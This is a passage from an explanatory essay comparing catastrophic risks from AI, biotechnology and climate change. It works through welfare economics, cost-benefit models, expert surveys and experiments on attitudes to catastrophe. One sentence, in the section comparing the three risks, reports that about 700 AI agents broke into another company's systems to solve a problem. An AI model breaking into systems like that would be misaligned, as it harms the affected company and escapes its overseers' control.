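Weitzman's main answer to his critics was that imposing a bound removes the infinity but makes the result depend on the bound. The table supports this, since raising λ from 6 to 1,000 nearly doubles the payment under the fat tail and barely changes it under the thin one. Enough evidence about s would eventually restore the thin-tailed answer for any fixed λ, but however much evidence there is, a high enough λ would move the result away from that answer again. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas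 than to the form he had given them.

The infinity therefore seems to come from the utility function and to be a poor reason for drastic policy. The sensitivity to the value placed on survival is a more serious problem, and it affects calculations about AI just as much.

Climate change differs in being slow. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe* emphasises the ocean's enormous thermal inertia and the long timescales of high climate sensitivity. If extreme warming takes centuries to arrive, people have longer to grow richer, adapt or change course. Weitzman accepted that slow harm leaves more time to learn, but pointed out that the climate keeps responding to past emissions for centuries, so people may already be committed to the warming by the time they learn that sensitivity is high.

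### Separating caution from patience

As in the growth models for AI, γ represents attitudes to both risk and time. A higher γ therefore makes climate policy more attractive as insurance but less attractive as a transfer to richer people in the future. The second effect is often larger.

Epstein–Zin preferences use one number for a person's aversion to risk and another for her attitude to unequal consumption over time. She first uses her aversion to risk to convert her uncertain future into a certainty equivalent, then uses the other number to weigh that amount against consumption today.

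Suppose consumption is 1 today and will rise to 4 in the future, but there is a 10% chance that a climate disaster will keep it at 1. The table shows the share of today's consumption that society would give up to remove this risk, with no discounting. In the last column, γ applies only to risk, and the attitude to time is the same as under logarithmic utility.

| γ | One number for both attitudes | Separate numbers |
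|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 7% | 23% |
| 4 | 3% | 48% |

If a single parameter represents both aversion to risk and aversion to inequality between generations, a society with a higher value pays less for climate protection, because it is less willing to make sacrifices for future people who will probably be four times as rich. A more risk-averse society pays more when the two attitudes have separate parameters.

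Using a 2015 climate model with Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate aversion to risk from aversion to uneven consumption over time, Kent Daniel and his co-authors also found that greater risk aversion raised the social cost of carbon, the value today of the damage from emitting one more tonne. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) points out that this model assumes a known rate of economic growth before climate damage, so people are automatically poor when climate outcomes are bad. The model therefore shows how caution can favour mitigation, but not whether mitigation works as insurance.

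### Whether mitigation narrows the spread of outcomes

Insurance pays out when the buyer is badly off. Cutting emissions reduces overall risk only if it helps most in futures where people are otherwise poor, and there are reasons to expect both this and the opposite:

- If climate sensitivity or the damage from each degree turns out to be high, people are poorer and avoided warming is worth more.
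- If technology improves quickly, people are richer, they emit more, and they have more for the climate to damage. Avoided warming is again worth more, but in a rich future.

Dietz and colleagues measure the balance with the climate beta, the percentage change in the benefit of cutting emissions that goes with a 1% rise in consumption. Mitigation narrows the spread of outcomes when beta is negative and widens it when beta is positive. Their simplified model gives a beta of around −19 when damage is the only uncertainty and costs about 5% of GDP, and about +2 when growth is the only uncertainty and damage rises with the square of temperature.

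To combine the two effects, they ran a modified version of DICE 50,000 times with ten uncertain quantities, including a fat-tailed climate sensitivity. The beta was between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century. With few controls on emissions, it then fell to about 0.5 by 2230, but limiting warming to roughly 2°C kept it between 0.9 and 1 throughout. Temporary but persistent shocks to productivity accounted for most of the result.

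On these estimates, mitigation adds to the risk that future generations bear. In the standard theory of asset pricing, people should then discount its benefits at

r = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

American financial markets have had a real risk-free rate of about 1.6% and a risk premium of about 4.8 percentage points. At these rates, a benefit of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $200 today if beta is 0, but only about $2 if beta is 1. The model with γ = 2 implies a premium of only 0.2 points, which makes the same benefit worth about $165 if beta is 1.

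However, a high beta also raises the expected benefit, because benefits that rise with consumption grow along with the economy. Dietz and colleagues conclude that this effect is larger, so a higher beta makes cutting emissions more valuable overall. In their formula, this holds when the risk premium is below the growth rate of consumption (about 2%) plus a small adjustment. The 0.2-point premium meets this condition. But they lean towards discounting with the market premium of nearly 5 points, with which their formula gives the opposite conclusion.

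Their beta also describes the average relationship across all 50,000 simulated futures, and the worst 0.1% make up only about 50 of them. Mitigation could widen the ordinary spread of outcomes and still protect against the rare disasters that worried Weitzman. Someone with γ = 2 might care mainly about the wider spread, while someone with Buchak's extreme caution would care about the protection against disaster. The value of λ also matters because it determines how much weight those 50 futures should get.

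### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show that when society faces many possible disasters, it can be a mistake to prevent every one for which the benefit of prevention exceeds the cost. In their simplest example, γ = 2 and two future disasters will each halve consumption unless society prevents them. If only one disaster threatened, people would give up 33% of consumption to prevent it. If both threatened, they would give up 40% to prevent just one, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining unit of consumption would matter more.

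Suppose preventing either disaster costs 35% of consumption and is worth 40%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should choose only one, because preventing both is worth 60%, not 80%. Once society has prevented one disaster, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the consumption it has left, which is less than the 35% cost.

Choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best can also fail. In another example, the most valuable single project costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Two others each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths. The best plan is to carry out only the two smaller projects.

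Martin and Pindyck then apply their full model to seven disasters that can happen repeatedly. The last two columns show what society would pay to remove each risk while the others remain, and whether the best overall plan includes removing it.

| Disaster | Expected number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of prevention | Worth with γ = 2 | Worth with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
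| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, prevent | 30.9%, prevent |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, prevent |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6%, prevent | 14.1%, prevent |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, prevent | 7.9%, accept |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, prevent | 9.6%, prevent |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, prevent | 8.2%, accept |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

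Every project is worth more than it costs, but the best plan includes five with γ = 2 and four with γ = 4. A more risk-averse society (one with a higher γ) gives priority to rare, severe disasters over frequent, mild ones, so it adds climate and drops bioterrorism and storms. It also takes fewer precautions, because each payment leaves it poorer and makes further payments harder to bear. If γ is high enough, it should prevent exactly one disaster. With γ = 1, society should carry out every project that is worth more than it costs.

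Martin and Pindyck call these numbers rough, and some of the decisions about which catastrophes to prevent are close. With γ = 2, the best plan would include preventing the climate catastrophe if that cost less than about 3.3% of consumption. The model excludes very fat tails, because they would make expected utility infinitely negative. It is therefore better suited to ranking severe but survivable disasters than risks of extinction.

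For extinction, it may be more useful to compare risks by the strength of the evidence about them. Weitzman lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation among the risks that might be as serious as climate change. In his theory, a risk deserves less fear when past observations or well-founded principles limit how bad its tail could be.

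Asteroids do well by this standard, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have struck. He gives 20°C of warming within two centuries a 1% chance, and calls it roughly 10,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact of a size that happens once in 100 million years. His numbers actually give 5,000, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. Genetically modified crops also worry him less, because evolution has already tried countless mutations, and those that people find useful rarely help a plant survive in the wild. That reasoning doesn't apply to a pathogen deliberately designed to spread.

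Weitzman ranked climate change as the most critical of these risks, but called this ranking perhaps "little more than raw intuition", and he did not analyse runaway computer systems. By his own standard, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the danger and no established principle limits the damage. A sudden AI catastrophe would also leave less time than warming does to notice the problem and respond.

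## Expert estimates for AI, biotechnology and climate change

Most current probabilities for AI disasters and engineered pandemics come from asking researchers and forecasters for their best guesses. These estimates can help test the common claim that AI and biotechnology are high-variance technologies, while climate change is a slower and more predictable loss. But the test requires estimates of both good and bad outcomes, and most surveys cover only the bad.

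### How AI researchers divide their probabilities

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that matches human abilities. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the questions to 549 people connected with AI, including the 100 most-cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used nearly the same five categories since 2016. In 2022 it received answers from 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. The table shows the average probability respondents gave each outcome.

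| Effect on humanity | Müller and Bostrom, everyone | Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | AI Impacts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| Roughly neutral | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 18% | 8% | 14% |

Both full samples put about two-fifths of the probability on the two extremes. The categories have no numerical values, so they don't give a variance. Averages can also be misleading. If half the researchers were sure of paradise and half were sure of extinction, the average would show a wide spread even though no individual was uncertain.

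*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many researchers' own forecasts therefore cover a wide range of outcomes, which is the best survey evidence that AI is high-variance.

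AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

The researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median for the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

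People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods notes that the invitation doesn't mention risk, and that about 95% of people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. A few worried specialists are therefore unlikely to have produced the 2023 median, though the response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%. Selection was much stronger at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, where the median audience member chose 40–60% before the discussion.

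Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a different survey, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. That is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, because someone can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

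### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers who build AI may be poor at forecasting its effects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months they made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their estimates. The study defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

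| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| An engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of about eight for AI and 100 for engineered pathogens, and months of argument barely narrowed the gaps.

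By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-run forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the people with accurate short-run forecasts did not share a particular view of extinction risk. The results are a reason to expect faster AI progress than the forecasters did, but not to prefer either group's estimate of the danger.

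The institute now runs a continuing panel of experts. Portfolio reports that the panel's median member expects much less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies do. Those leaders know more about their own systems, but they also have an interest in making those systems sound powerful.

### What a 10% estimate refers to

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" for extinction while others include much broader disasters. A figure of 10% recurs in the debate, with several meanings:

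- The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit.
- The philosopher Toby Ord gave 10% to an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that he multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives.
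- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% to human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- More than 270 experts assessed a 10% chance that AI would kill over a million people or cause over $100 billion in losses within five years, unless developers add safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports this figure from a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

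The last of these is far less severe than the others, since $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The time limits also matter, because a 10% chance spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, while the same chance over a century is about 0.1% a year. In Jones's simplest model, a society with γ = 2 would run the AI for about four years at the 1% rate and 26 years at the 0.1% rate.

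The form of a question also affects the answers. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098, although the second would seem to follow from the first. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI at a few per cent when they answered in percentages. When the institute gave examples of very unlikely events and let people answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to about 1 in 30 million.

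Experts' probability estimates can still show whether a concern is widespread among informed people and whether it is growing. AI Impacts argues that the answers disprove the belief that nobody working on AI fears an existential catastrophe. It also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as a reason for more careful study.

### Disagreement and variance

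Researchers' estimates differ enough to reverse the society's decision about the tenfold gain. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. At a 1% risk, the society should go ahead whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, but at 25% it should do so only if γ is 1. The comparison is rough because the survey question covers more than a single gamble, but the choice of expert matters at least as much here as the choice of γ.

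The decision also depends on how the society combines the estimates. If it gives every researcher equal weight, it should use the mean, because the technology's expected utility falls in proportion to the probability of extinction. With γ = 2 and a cutoff of 13%, the society would refuse the technology if it used the mean of about 18%, but accept it if it used the median of 10%. The few people who answer close to 100% strongly affect the mean, so a society that distrusts extreme answers has some reason to use a lower figure.

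Disagreement between experts is different from variance in outcomes. Suppose all ten members of one panel think a technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction. On another panel, nine think it is certainly safe and one thinks it is certain to cause extinction. A society that gives every expert equal weight faces a 10% risk with the same variance in both cases, and should go ahead in both if γ = 2.

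The two panels differ in value when the society can find out who is right before deciding. Finding out does not help with the first panel, because everyone on it agrees. With the second, it raises expected utility from 6.21 to 6.81, because the society can adopt the technology if it is safe and keep today's utility of 6 if it is not. A society averse to unknown probabilities would also treat the panels differently. If it judged the technology by its most pessimistic adviser, it would accept the technology on the first panel's advice and refuse it on the second's.

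Real disagreements about AI combine both situations. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. Three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and some said too little was known to estimate it. More research might settle some of these differences, but many of the respondents would probably remain unsure even with the same evidence.

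### Engineered pandemics and medical gains

Estimates for biotechnology come from fewer people and cover an even wider range. Shulman and Thornley collect several of them:

- Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century.
- Forecasters on the website Metaculus give a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. They give a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause, which makes 7.6% overall.
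- In 2008, the median participant at a conference on global catastrophes gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction.

The benefits are easier to measure. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that vaccination had saved 154 million lives in 50 years, or about 3 million a year. A 3% chance of losing today's population over a century is about 2.5 million expected deaths a year, nearly as many as vaccination saved. But with the superforecasters' 0.01%, it is roughly 10,000 a year. A risk-neutral person could therefore be mildly worried about biotechnology or strongly in favour of it, depending on whose estimate she believes.

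Future gains are less certain. In 2020, the research institute of the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that new biological methods could reduce the global burden of disease by 1% to 3% over the following 10 to 20 years, and that science conceivable at the time could eventually address 45% of it. The 45% figure is a possible gain rather than an expected one, because it depends on discoveries, trials and manufacturing that may never succeed.

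These gains and dangers only partly overlap. Someone who understands how viruses infect cells can use that knowledge to make a vaccine or a weapon. But most medical progress doesn't require making a pathogen more contagious or deadly, so a society could avoid the most dangerous experiments and keep most of the benefits.

AI may increase the risk from biotechnology. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity and biology experts about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. With fairly cheap safeguards on the AI and on companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to about 0.4%.

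### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, a danger that earlier surveys had not considered. Many molecules in living things, such as proteins and DNA, can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same forms. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite ones. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria rely on the shape of molecules, so they might fail to recognise or destroy a mirror cell. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

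Nobody can make such a cell yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had worked towards making one, which makes their warning more credible. They gave no probability of disaster, and there is no good evidence for estimating one. The probability would depend on whether someone built the bacteria, whether the bacteria escaped, and whether they could find enough food in a world of ordinary molecules.

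Scientists discussed the warning at international meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Most of the remaining dispute is about where research should stop. Some chemists want to develop parts of a mirror cell's machinery because mirror-image drugs break down slowly in the body, and they object to limits on that work.

Chemists can already make small mirror-image molecules without mirror organisms, so living mirror bacteria would add little benefit. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths. Both a risk-neutral society and a volatility-averse one would refuse to create them. Mirror life is therefore a poor example of a technology with large possible gains and large possible losses, because nearly all the variation in its possible outcomes comes from the losses.

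### Current ranges for climate change

Climate scientists can base their estimates on measurements and physics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged in 2021 that climate sensitivity probably lies between 2.5°C and 4°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. In late 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or 2.3°C to 2.5°C if governments keep their pledges. For a middle path of emissions, the IPCC's best estimate is 2.7°C of warming late this century, with a range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C.

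Economic damage is much less certain than warming. In the 2023 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, 3°C of warming reduces output by about 3%. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner reviewed many studies in 2017 and favoured a loss of 7% to 10% for the same warming. In 2024, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a loss of 12% for every degree. Another prominent 2024 paper projected that average income would be 19% lower by mid-century, but *Nature* retracted it after critics found errors in the data.

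These losses are relative to a world without warming. If income per person grows by 1.5% a year for 75 years, it triples. A 30% loss would still leave people about twice as rich as today on average, though many in poor and hot countries could be much worse off. The plausible damage from climate change therefore ranges widely, but most of that range falls far short of extinction.

Ord put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. John Halstead, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, struggled to reach an estimate above 1 in 100,000 for the direct risk of extinction, even over all time. Both figures are personal judgements, but it is hard to find a plausible way for heat alone to kill everyone.

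The indirect risk could be larger. Climate change might cause crop failures, migration or war, which could make countries less careful with other dangers. Ord's estimate for all existential risks together is about 1 in 6. If climate change raised the other risks by 1% of their current level, it would add about 0.16 percentage points, more than his figure for climate change. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises existential risk researchers for assessing threats one at a time, a method that easily misses such effects. The objection is sound, though nobody has measured how much climate change affects the risk from AI or engineered pandemics.

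### Comparing the three

| | Advanced AI | Biotechnology | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible upside of going ahead | Much greater wealth and longer lives | Large medical gains | Avoiding the cost of emission cuts, roughly 1–3% of GDP in 2050 |
| Time for a disaster to develop | Possibly days, possibly decades | Weeks to years | Decades to centuries |
| Reversibility | None after extinction, little after a lasting loss of control | Epidemics can end, but mirror bacteria might persist | Warming lasts for centuries |
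| Chance to learn | Small failures may give warning | Past epidemics and laboratory leaks | Long records, though effects are delayed |
| Who could cause a disaster | A few leading developers, with more likely to follow | A growing number of trained people | Billions of emitters together |
| Whether the best and worst outcomes share a cause | Largely | Partly | Hardly |

The first and last rows best explain why people call AI high-variance. Jones sees a link between AI's upside and its downside that has no close parallel in climate change. Burning fossil fuels has brought large benefits, but cleaner energy can provide most of them. The best realistic result of not cutting emissions is that warming proves mild and society saves a few per cent of its income.

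Speed affects how much a society can learn before it is too late. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has said that AI may not leave decades to respond, as climate change did, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. AI gives some warning. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems to solve a problem. Developers can study such incidents, but a more capable system might not fail in a limited way first.

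The number of people who could cause a disaster matters most for biotechnology. If 1,000 people could each release a deadly pathogen, and each had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the annual risk would be about 1%. With 10,000 such people, it would be about 10%. Shulman and Thornley think a significant number of people can already cause a biological catastrophe, and they expect that number to grow. There are currently far fewer leading AI developers, which makes an agreement between them easier in principle, but a single developer that broke it could endanger everyone. Climate change differs from both because no single emitter could cause a catastrophe.

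### Slowing AI and cutting emissions

The two main precautions affect the spread of outcomes differently. Suppose an excellent future is worth 300, an ordinary one 100 and extinction 0. The table compares fast AI development with a slower pace that halves the chances of both extremes. The probabilities are invented, and the last column uses the risk function r(p) = p².

| | Excellent | Ordinary | Extinction | Expected value | Standard deviation | REU |
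|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 20% | 70% | 10% | 130 | 90 | 89 |
| Slower AI | 10% | 85% | 5% | 115 | 65 | 92 |

A risk-neutral society prefers fast development, and one with this risk function prefers the slower pace.

Suppose that without emission cuts there is a 5% chance that severe warming reduces welfare from 100 to 70. Cuts reduce welfare by 1 unit but lower that chance to 1%. They raise the expected value from 98.5 to 98.7 and reduce the standard deviation from 6.5 to 3. Both societies should make the cuts, because they give up only a small amount in the good outcome. Volatility preference matters more for slowing AI, where caution means giving up much more.

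The contrast depends on what slowing AI achieves. If the extra time reduced the risk of extinction and only postponed the excellent future, the slower path would have an expected value of about 135, minus the value lost to the delay, and a risk-neutral society might prefer it too. Safety research that doesn't slow development would also mainly reduce the risk of very bad outcomes. Emission cuts don't always narrow the spread of outcomes, since Dietz and colleagues found that their benefits are often largest in futures that are already rich.

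Cremer and Kemp point out that Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, even if people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years. They think most people would reject this view, and argue that a field concerned with everyone's survival should not build such an unusual view into its definitions. They are right that the definition matters, because someone who accepts it would count a permanent ban on AI as one of the worst outcomes, while someone who rejects it could see the same ban as a precaution.

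Survey estimates may also already assume that AI development will slow somewhat. One of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI. If so, their low estimates do not show that restrictions are unnecessary. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34% of respondents preferred faster AI development worldwide over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% preferred a slower one.

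### Tipping points and gradual harms from AI

Climate change can also bring sudden or irreversible changes. At a tipping point, a small amount of extra warming starts a change that continues by itself. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet could pass such a point at around 1.5°C of warming, though the melting would take thousands of years. They estimated that the main Atlantic current could collapse at around 4°C, with a range of 1.4°C to 8°C, and that the collapse could take as little as 15 years.

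Tipping points make climate change less predictable than its central estimates imply. In a 2021 model, Simon Dietz and three co-authors found that tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a 10% chance of more than doubling it. These effects add considerably to the risk of very bad outcomes, and a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation could happen faster than some harms from AI. But tipping points add no comparable upside, so climate change still has a different distribution of outcomes from AI, even where it is equally irreversible.

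AI could also do damage slowly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classifies two of them as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the experts give roughly a 25% chance that two more will become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that people could lose control without a sudden takeover, as companies and governments came to depend on AI and had less need for human workers, soldiers and voters.

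AI Impacts' main question combines extinction with a loss of human control, which could be gradual, so the median answer of 10% does not show how much of the danger researchers expect to be sudden. A gradual loss would give people more time to notice the problem. But as with emissions, each step could benefit whoever took it, and reversing course could become harder as people lost influence.

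## Experiments and surveys on attitudes to catastrophe

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines a person as catastrophe-averse if she prefers a narrower spread in the number of deaths when the expected number stays the same. She thinks a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones's planner is neutral between the two. Someone with the opposite preference is catastrophe-accepting.

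Intuitions differ on whether people should share a risk of death. The American president and vice-president don't fly together, so that no single crash can kill both. But Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together if one of the four available aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each person has a 25% chance of boarding the defective aircraft however they travel, and flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others.

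### Few large accidents or many small ones

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to make such choices on behalf of others. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

In the most famous study, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to combat a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of the people who read this description, 78% chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43% chose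 the certain outcome.

A preference that reverses when the wording changes is weak evidence of a settled attitude. But describing outcomes in terms of deaths does seem to produce a consistent result. In 1983, Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of deaths and their probability, and at least 70% of his subjects chose the gamble in every version.

Questions about accidents get similar answers. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% agreed, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public also preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. About 40% of the public administrators in the same study took each side, and the rest were indifferent.

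The three results that show aversion are less alike:

- In 1982, Max Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unnamed person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. One hundred approved of the sacrifice. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.
- A French study asked 22 senior officials what chance of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 10% chance of one with 10 deaths. A neutral person would answer 1% and 0.1%. The officials' answers showed strong aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their jobs.
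- Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues asked people to choose between energy policies with different risks. People paid more attention to how many would die in a nuclear accident than to how unlikely it was.

Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance is evidence about fairness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 subjects how to distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Sharing it equally would give everyone a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would lower their risk to 5% and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options mean ten expected deaths, but 52 of the 53 subjects chose to share the serum equally.

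Sharing counts as the more catastrophic option because its spread of deaths is slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 3.00 compared with 2.96. Nobody would notice that difference, but it is obvious that the other option abandons the southerners. Rheinberger and Treich think that dislike of unequal outcomes may be the most important reason people give catastrophe-accepting answers in general.

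Responsibility and emotion may also affect attitudes to catastrophe. In a 2010 study of road safety, Rheinberger's subjects said a planner should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but regarded a rare large one as bad luck. People seem to feel each additional death less strongly as the total rises, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing.

Rheinberger measured attitudes to catastrophe by assuming that people judge how bad an accident is by raising the number of deaths to some power. A power of 1 means they are neutral, and a higher power means they are averse to catastrophe. His estimate was 0.84, so one accident with 100 deaths would be about as bad as 48 separate deaths. By the same formula, the extinction of eight billion people would be about as bad as 208 million separate deaths. Hardly anyone would defend that conclusion, and an experiment about a handful of road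 deaths a year gives no reason to accept it.

### How bad people think extinction is

In all these experiments, most of humanity survives. Extinction differs because nobody is left to recover. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think this makes it uniquely bad, using a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes:

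- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills 100%

People who ranked A best and C worst then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", A to B or B to C. Those who chose B to C counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. The study included 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

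| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
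| Survivors' descendants have an excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long-term future. In one version of the study, they reminded participants that humanity could recover from a catastrophe short of extinction and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. This reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the last version, participants were told that humanity would recover and have a future without war, crime or depression.

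The basic version is a demanding test of whether people find extinction uniquely bad. If only deaths mattered, the first difference would be four times the second, since it involves 80% of the population rather than 20%. To call the second difference greater, a person must think that losing humanity's future is worse than the deaths of another 60% of people alive today. Someone who thought it was as bad as the deaths of half the people alive today would be counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad. Some people may also have doubted that civilisation could recover from B.

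The answers help show where people place extinction on the utility scale, which affects the risk cutoff as much as γ does. They don't measure volatility preference, because none of the outcomes involves a gamble. The answers differ so much between versions that no single placement can be treated as the public's view.

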